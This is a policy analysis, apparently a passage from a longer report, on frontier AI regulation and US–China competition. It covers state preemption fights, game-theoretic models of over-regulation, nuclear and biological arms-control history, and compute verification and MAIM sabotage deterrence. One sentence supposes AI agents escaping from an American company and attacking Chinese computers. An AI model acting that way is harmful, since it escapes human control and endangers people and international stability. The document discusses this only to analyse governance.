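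Medical devices are a closer match for an approval system. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern found that the first high-risk device of its kind spent about seven months longer in American review than the devices that followed it. A similar delay for the first AI model with a new ability could equal most of the American lead. Stern also found that reviews became much shorter after the regulator published clear guidelines. Research into better safety tests could therefore make a future approval system faster as well as more reliable.

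### One federal law or many state laws

Some people who worry about China object more to separate state rules than to regulation itself. Vlasto, who represents an industry-backed political fund, said in an interview that a patchwork of state rules would "slow us in the race against China" (BusinessGhana, *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group, estimated that a ten-year pause on state AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion (S&P Global, 2025). The estimate covers AI rules of every kind, not only safety rules.

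The cost of duplicated safety paperwork is much smaller. If all 50 states imposed separate duties costing $2.8 million each, the total would be $140 million, or about 0.2 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue. Conflicting or very strict laws would be a bigger problem. If one large state required approval before release, it could delay a model for the whole country.

Congress has twice declined to override state AI laws. On 1 July 2025, the Senate struck a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from President Trump's budget bill (Hung (2026), *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in November (Jung (2026), *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*), and supporters considered adding an override to the annual defence bill, but that failed too. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argued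 that the industry had used a lot of political capital and gained little.

The administration next tried to act without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, it set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has this power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado weakened its AI law in May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that xAI and the Justice Department brought against the law.

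Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, looked for a compromise. Their draft Great American AI Act, released in June, would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, but not their use (eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its sweeping override of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

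In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, and would stop states from adding duties in those three areas. Obernolte says the bill would give developers clear rules and keep the United States ahead (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

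As of December 2026, Congress has not overridden the state laws, so they remain in force. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and Trahan now wants a federal minimum that would leave stricter state laws in place. This would protect the states' power but keep much of the patchwork of laws the industry objects to. Someone would also have to decide which state laws count as stricter.

### When requiring safety is over-regulation

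A rule can require more caution than the danger justifies. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) works out when this happens in a race much like the one in the volunteer experiment. A careless developer moves s times as fast as a careful one, but has a probability p of a setback that destroys all its gains. Over time, developers copy whichever approach earns more.

If the prize is near and much larger than the profits along the way, two conditions determine whether a rule is useful:

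- Careful development is better for the developers as a group if p > 1 − 1/s.
- Careful development spreads without a rule if p > 1 − 1/(3s).

The first condition compares a race in which everyone is careful with one in which everyone is careless. Careless developers reach the prize s times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p, so they do better if s × (1 − p) is greater than 1. The second condition is harder to meet because a careless developer who races against a careful one takes the whole prize instead of sharing it.

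| Speed gained by skipping precautions | A rule does harm if the risk is | A rule helps if the risk is | Developers are careful anyway if the risk is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | Below 9 percent | 9 to 70 percent | Above 70 percent |
| 50 percent | Below 33 percent | 33 to 78 percent | Above 78 percent |
| 100 percent | Below 50 percent | 50 to 83 percent | Above 83 percent |

Cheap precautions are therefore worth requiring at much lower levels of risk than expensive ones. In a long race, where regular profits matter more than the distant prize, developers may be too careful, and in the model it is sometimes better to encourage them to take risks.

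These limits are too high for a catastrophe that would hurt the public, because the model includes only the developers' gains and losses. Suppose skipping precautions makes development 50 percent faster, but a disaster also does the public harm worth nine times what a careful developer expects to earn. A simple extension of the first condition to include this harm lowers the limit from 33 percent to about 5 percent.

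A regulator also may not know how large the risk is. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, found that punishing all risk-taking can reduce welfare when the danger is low. They propose letting developers choose whether to make a binding promise to be careful. The promise takes effect only if their competitor makes it too, and a developer who breaks it faces a penalty that slows them down. Developers who refuse can take risks without punishment, but they lose the benefit of a careful competitor. In the model, when the race is short, this works well at every level of risk.

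The White House Accord contains promises but no penalties. California's law comes closer to having both, because the state can fine a company for breaking its own safety plan. But a right to refuse makes less sense when a disaster would also harm people who had no say.

### The price of insurance

Amodei has described safety measures as insurance worth some loss of growth. In August 2025, John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, suggested to him that the greatest risk might be slowing AI down and losing its benefits. Amodei replied that if AI could produce 10 percent annual economic growth, he would accept 9 percent to insure against its dangers (*A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

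After ten years, an economy growing at 9 percent a year would be almost 9 percent smaller than one growing at 10 percent, and about 13 months behind it. Its total income over the decade would be about 5.5 percent lower. Judged by that income alone, giving up the percentage point of growth would be worthwhile if doing so lowered the chance of losing everything at the start of the decade by about six percentage points. If people also count the lives at stake and everything after the decade, a much smaller reduction would be enough.

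Amodei was comparing growth with safety, not the United States with China, and his numbers were only an illustration. If American AI itself fell 13 months behind schedule while China kept its pace, the United States would lose its lead. To prevent that, he would need either a shorter delay or a way to make China slow down too.

### Rules that protect a lead

Some safety rules could lengthen a country's lead by preventing thefts and accidents that would shorten it. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and there is a 30 percent chance that China will steal its best model and wipe out the lead. The expected lead is then 4.2 months. If a security rule delays American companies by a month but cuts the chance of theft to 10 percent, the expected lead rises to 4.5 months. California's law only requires companies to explain how they protect their models, so it probably reduces the chance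 of theft by much less.

The attack on Hugging Face interrupted OpenAI's training for longer than any reporting duty is likely to. Kahn reports that the company paused parts of its training for two weeks afterwards, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. A rule requiring OpenAI to monitor its models properly beforehand might have saved it time.

Public distrust can slow developers too. The investor Gavin Baker worries that the public's dislike of AI is feeding opposition to data centres and endangering American leadership. He blames Amodei's warnings. Amodei sees "a crisis of trust" that companies must fix by delivering real benefits. Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, argues in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* that minimum standards can stop companies from cutting corners without harming innovation,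 and says New York has already done this for cybersecurity. So far there is little sign that AI safety laws have reduced this distrust. In the September poll, taken more than eight months after California's law took effect, most Americans still doubted that AI companies had done enough to prevent serious harm.

Badly designed rules could also make theft easier. The federal testing bill would let officials demand a model's code, training data and weights, so spies could try to steal them from the government as well as from the company. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objects that the audits in the bipartisan legislation could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Testers could reduce this risk by working on the company's own computers, as embedded evaluators can, so that the weights stay there.

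## Whether the leading country can set norms and win agreements

A country's safety rules bind foreign companies only when they do business there, and they do not bind foreign governments. Supporters of a national lead expect it to ease this problem because they think other countries will copy the leader, depend on its technology or have to bargain with it. But a country can have some kinds of influence without a lead if it has a large market or a good reputation.

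### How one country influences another

The easiest way for a country to set norms is by example. In May 2024, 16 AI companies from several countries promised at a summit in Seoul to publish plans for managing severe risks. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments. The timing suggests that they were following the Seoul companies, although the Chinese government also wanted such promises, and promises are easy to copy. The leading country's example gets the most attention, but other countries can set one too. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute is prominent in testing even though no British-owned company builds frontier models.

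A government can also set conditions for selling in its market. Companies comply to keep their customers there, so this influence depends on having a large, rich population rather than good engineers.

A country needs a lead to set conditions on the use of its technology, because buyers with a good substitute can refuse the conditions. The United States has more leverage with chips than with models, since anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model that is only months behind the best American ones. In 2024 the Emirati AI company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. But that deal was meant to keep China out, and it did not make access to American technology depend on how carefully G42 trained its models.

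Companies tend to adopt a technical standard when it is convenient to use the same one as everyone else. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to other software, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it within about five months. Safety tests are less convenient, so companies usually need a push from customers or regulators to adopt them. Government testing bodies are trying to agree on methods. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), several countries have formed an International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and tested models together.

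Finally, a government can bargain directly with a rival, offering something it wants or threatening something it fears.

| Kind of influence | What it needs most | Does it need a technological lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Attention and credibility | No, but a lead helps |
| Access to a market | Many rich customers | No |
| Access to technology | Products without a good substitute | Yes |
| Technical standards | Expertise and many users | No, but a lead helps |
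| Bargaining | Something the rival wants or fears | Disputed |

### The Brussels effect

The European Union has no company at the frontier of AI, so it is a good test of how much influence a market can give a government without a lead in the technology. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung applied it to AI and distinguished two forms. Companies may follow EU rules everywhere because one product is cheaper to run than two, or other governments may pass similar laws. They expected both to happen with parts of the AI Act.

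Companies are most likely to follow a rule everywhere if it affects how they train a model. Suppose a European rule adds $20 million to the cost of training, and a separate model for Europe would cost $500 million. A company that wants European customers will train one model to the European standard. But if the rule just requires a warning label, the company can show it only to Europeans.

OpenAI's dispute with Italy in 2023 looks like an early case. The Italian privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT at the end of March. In late April, days before the service returned to Italy, OpenAI let users everywhere keep their conversations out of training. The company may have been planning this anyway. More recently, most leading American developers signed the EU's code of practice.

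Companies can also refuse. Meta did not sign the code, and in 2024 it declined to license some of its new models to users in Europe. A company that can do without European sales, or delay them, can avoid European rules.

Other governments have borrowed from the EU too. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" uses of AI, much as the EU does for "high-risk" uses. Brazil's Senate passed a bill with a similar structure in December 2024. But Europe's weakness in AI may have made it less sure of its rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, after complaints that they would hold European companies back.

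The EU can influence what American companies do without leading in AI, because those companies want to sell in its market. The market gives it much less power over a Chinese government project, or over any developer that does not need to sell in Europe.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States once had a far greater lead in a dangerous technology than it has in AI. In 1946 it was the only country with atomic bombs. That June, Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American offer to dispose of them once international controls were working. An international authority would own or control everything from uranium mines to the most dangerous plants, and its inspectors would have wide access. No country could veto punishment for violations.

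The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, banning and destroying the weapons first and arranging the controls afterwards. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Even after destroying them, the Americans would have known how to build more. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further.

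The American nuclear monopoly seems to have made Moscow more determined to catch up. Stalin ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, two weeks after the attack on Hiroshima. The terms of the offer were also hard to accept, and the Americans tested two bombs in the Pacific during the negotiations. Stalin might have rejected any plan that let foreign inspectors into his country. Even a monopoly can fail to secure an agreement, but this case is not evidence that a smaller lead would have worked better.

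As Rendall and colleagues note, some writers want to put advanced AI research under an international monopoly modelled on these plans. Governments would again dispute the order of steps, with each wanting the other to stop first. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal also follows Baruch's order, since the United States would make its offer only after its victory was clear.

### Giving up biological weapons

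Unilateral restraint had more success. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to promise the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them, opened for signature in 1972, and the Soviet Union signed immediately.

Nixon gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. The United States could deter attacks with nuclear weapons, and his advisers doubted that biological weapons were useful in battle. They also saw that these weapons might help poorer countries threaten America. Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons earlier in 1969, so the American decision helped an existing effort. Advanced AI is far more valuable to its owners than biological weapons were, which makes it much harder to renounce.

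The Biological Weapons Convention had no system of inspection, and the Soviet Union broke it with a secret programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A defector revealed the size of the programme in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

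Ken Alibek, a former leader of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon had stopped the American one. They thought the Americans had just hidden their work better. One country's restraint can create a norm that other governments do not want to break openly, but a suspicious rival needs proof that the restraint is real before it will also comply in secret.

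### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 20 September 2026, four months after the Beijing summit, Bessent proposed a system through which the United States and China would warn each other about AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of those talks.

Five days later, at the end of President Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced the result. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which describe a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The texts are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese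 one has "AI". Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) also reports that the two armed forces will sign a memorandum on communicating in a crisis.

If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government, and a quick warning through the channel could stop it from retaliating. But Beijing would have to know that the warning was honest. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government that decides for itself which incidents are serious may also keep quiet about embarrassing ones. Regular contact beforehand therefore matters as much as the channel itself, which is the theme of *Before the first AI crisis, Washington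 and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

The dialogue's exchanges on testing would be useful to both countries, and neither would lose its place in the AI race by taking part. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected exchanges on "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

President Trump has been less consistent. On the Tuesday after the September summit, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for ensuring that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC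 that they both wanted "at least minimum guardrails", though he admitted they had not defined them (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he spoke against global regulation of AI the same day.

The United States announced the tighter limits on Chinese access to chips three days before the meeting. The meeting still went ahead, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm mood despite the friction. So export controls have not stopped the two governments from talking about AI. But neither has agreed to limit what it builds, so American pressure has not led China to hold back.

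### What China and Britain propose

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China supported human control of AI, testing and assessment according to risk, and a larger role for developing countries. It also opposed exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt AI supply chains. The objection to supply chain disruption clearly refers to American chip controls, so adopting China's idea of fair governance would remove one of the main tools for keeping China behind.

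In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* reports that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. China's partners came mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times. China has attracted them even though its best models are still behind America's. China offers cheap or free models, training, and a voice in an organisation that the United States does not run. Whether this improves safety depends on what the organisation does, and countries that join mainly for technology may not press China about the risk of losing control of AI.

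The United Nations offers a wider forum. Its scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report in July 2026, and governments held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. These bodies can help countries agree on the evidence, but they cannot compel a developer to do anything.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office reported that Andy Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair and host the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and will use that position to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

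Britain has done something like this before. In 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed its Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI. But the declaration set no limits, and because the G20 works by consensus, the United States or China could weaken a stronger agreement there. The promise of independent checks is the most ambitious part of the compact, and if governments drop it, the rest could become another list of principles. Burnham has suggested that the international principles should come before a British AI law, so for now he is asking other countries to accept duties that Britain has not imposed on its own companies.

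### What an agreement would have to verify

An agreement to slow AI development would be of little use if either side could race in secret. Inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips each country had, where they were, and what companies were doing with them.

Large training runs are hard to hide. California's law applies to runs starting at 10^26 computing operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a run of that size would occupy about 29,000 of them for 100 days. With cooling and other equipment, the chips would use about 40 megawatts, as much as about 30,000 American homes. Satellite images can show the buildings, cooling systems and power lines.

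But inspectors would have to account for almost every chip. If a country had two million advanced chips and inspectors missed 2 percent, the 40,000 uncounted chips would be more than enough for this run. A cheat could also divide the work among ten small sites or use newer chips, which need less power for the same work.

| What inspectors need to know | What they could check with present methods | What remains difficult |
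|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Output of the few factories that make advanced chips, and declared stocks | Smuggled chips and those hidden before the first count |
| Location of data centres | Large sites, from satellite images and electricity use | Small, scattered or disguised sites |
| Use of the chips | Company records and interviews, if the country allows inspectors in | Proof that a site is serving customers and not training a new model |
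| Progress in research | Published findings and tests of released models | Better methods that need few chips, and secret use of AI in research |

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check training runs without watching every chip all the time:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model weights it is working on. The fingerprint is a short code that does not reveal the weights.
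2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors take a sample of the chips and check whether the fingerprints match the declared run. They can repeat small parts of the training to confirm that the record is genuine.

This would need chips secure enough to resist tampering by a government that had them in its own buildings. Engineers would have to develop and test that security before an agreement could rely on it. Embedded evaluators could start sooner, and might also notice better research methods, which satellite images can't show. But their access depends on the host country, and a government would not invite them into a secret project.

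Inspection also carries military risks. Coe and Vaynman, cited in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Inspectors can use what they learn to help a rival target data centres or copy training code. Less intrusive methods, such as Shavit's fingerprints, would therefore make agreements easier to reach, in addition to making cheating harder.

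### Why an agreement may weaken with time

*Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan's companion paper on restraint between countries, works out how good the inspection has to be. In its main example, the follower is six months behind, initially gets 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader, and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped.

An agreement to pause leaves both countries better off than a race, because it lowers the risk of catastrophe and saves development costs. But each could gain by advancing in secret. To deter this, the other country has to discover the breach while it still has time to restart its own programme, a period Gan calls the response window. The agreement can last if the monitoring it needs costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

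The less time countries have to catch a secret programme before it is too late, the better their monitoring must be. For a 90 percent chance of catching the programme within 12 months, a country needs about a 17 percent chance of finding it each month. If the country has only six months, it needs about a 32 percent chance each month.

The time the follower would need to catch up shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats, because companies keep installing chips and a country that broke the agreement later could advance faster. In the example, this time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. The agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs when the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause.

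| Terms of the agreement | How long the two countries can sustain it |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do matching, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* includes a five-year pause, much longer than any of these. A limit on new chips could help, since the time limit depends on how fast computing power grows. Cheaper monitoring and faster responses would also help. Even then, racing remains an equilibrium in the model, so two countries that could sustain an agreement may never make one.

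The months in this example are not forecasts, because they depend on Gan's assumptions about how much each country values control, safety and money. His monitoring costs also leave out the military risk of admitting inspectors. He fixes the time for responding to a breach by the leader at 12 months, but if that time shrank as well, the agreement could fail sooner. This assumption is important because China would have the most reason to worry about such a breach.

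The paper also gives a reason not to rely on American restraint alone. If the follower keeps racing, some domestic rules make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one. A monthly ceiling on risk and a rule against using new models for research both have this effect. They slow the leader most in the late stages, so the follower can draw level when AI is already very powerful. Requiring minimum shares of computing power for other uses spreads the delay more evenly and avoids some of this danger.

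### Sabotage as an alternative

If governments cannot verify an agreement, they might still frighten each other into restraint by threatening sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a name that recalls the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It is the sabotage proposal that worried Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that no major power would let a rival gain control of the world through AI if it could prevent this by sabotage.

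A threatened country could begin by spying on its rival's projects. It might then secretly damage a training run with a cyberattack, openly attack the data centre or its power supply, or finally bomb it. To make the standoff stable, Hendrycks and his colleagues want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate. They also want data centres built far from cities, and some inspection so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial project by mistake. Their wider strategy includes keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and building up domestic chip production.

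The threat of sabotage makes a lead much less valuable, because a rival could stop a country that is a year ahead before it finishes. Supporters of racing therefore cannot assume that the leader will get to use its advantage. Fear of sabotage may also make both sides more willing to accept inspectors.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation questioned the comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and Cold War deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence mostly threatens to punish an attack that everyone would notice, whereas MAIM requires a government to attack first, based on what it believes about a rival's research. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Arnold objects that spies who watch chips and data centres may miss a breakthrough in methods or mistake ordinary work for a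 threat.

False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that a rival makes a dash for superintelligence. An intelligence agency detects 90 percent of dashes, but in a year without one it has a 5 percent chance of reporting one. Almost three-quarters of its alarms would then be false. A country that bombed a data centre after every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that had not crossed any red line.

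Repeated sabotage would also encourage developers to hide and protect their data centres. Hendrycks and his colleagues can reply that governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone approves of it, so they should discuss the limits beforehand. That is a good reason for talks about red lines, but a weaker reason to rely on threats instead of an agreement, because threats and agreements require much the same information about what the other side is doing.

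### Does a larger lead make a rival readier to agree?

Cold War history gives some support to each side. The United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons in 1963, when it agreed with the Soviet Union and Britain to stop testing them in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States and the Soviet Union could each detect such tests from outside the other's territory. The treaty also left them free to test underground, so the Soviet Union could still try to catch up.

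In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected an American proposal to limit missile defences. The two countries signed their first treaties on missiles and missile defences in 1972, by which time the Soviet Union had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States. Other things had changed too, but a weaker country has an obvious reason to refuse a freeze until it has caught up.

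China can agree to a hotline or an exchange of testing methods while it is behind, because neither would set it back in the race. A freeze on AI development would preserve America's lead, so Beijing might accept one only if it feared losing control of AI more than it disliked second place. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. That is more likely if both governments see the danger. At present, each sees "the other as the problem", according to the headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026).

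American pressure may also strengthen China's determination to catch up. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators agree that more restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Chinese state media have an interest in making this claim, but the Soviet response to the American nuclear monopoly makes it plausible.

In Gan's model, however, an agreement is easier to police when the follower has fewer resources. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, instead of 12. Deterring a secret advance would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A lead based on chips therefore gives the United States more time to respond to cheating, even if it makes China less willing to sign.

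The same chips are probably the most valuable thing the United States could offer. China wants them, and the United States could relax its export controls in return for verified limits on training. Amodei rejects this trade. He praises the hotline and wants more coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". In the model, if the trade gave China as much computing power as the United States, the 4.4 months would be below the 6.9 that the agreement needs, and the agreement could not last at the monitoring costs Gan assumes. A smaller concession might work, such as chips kept in data centres open to inspectors, because the United States could cut off further supplies if China broke the agreement.
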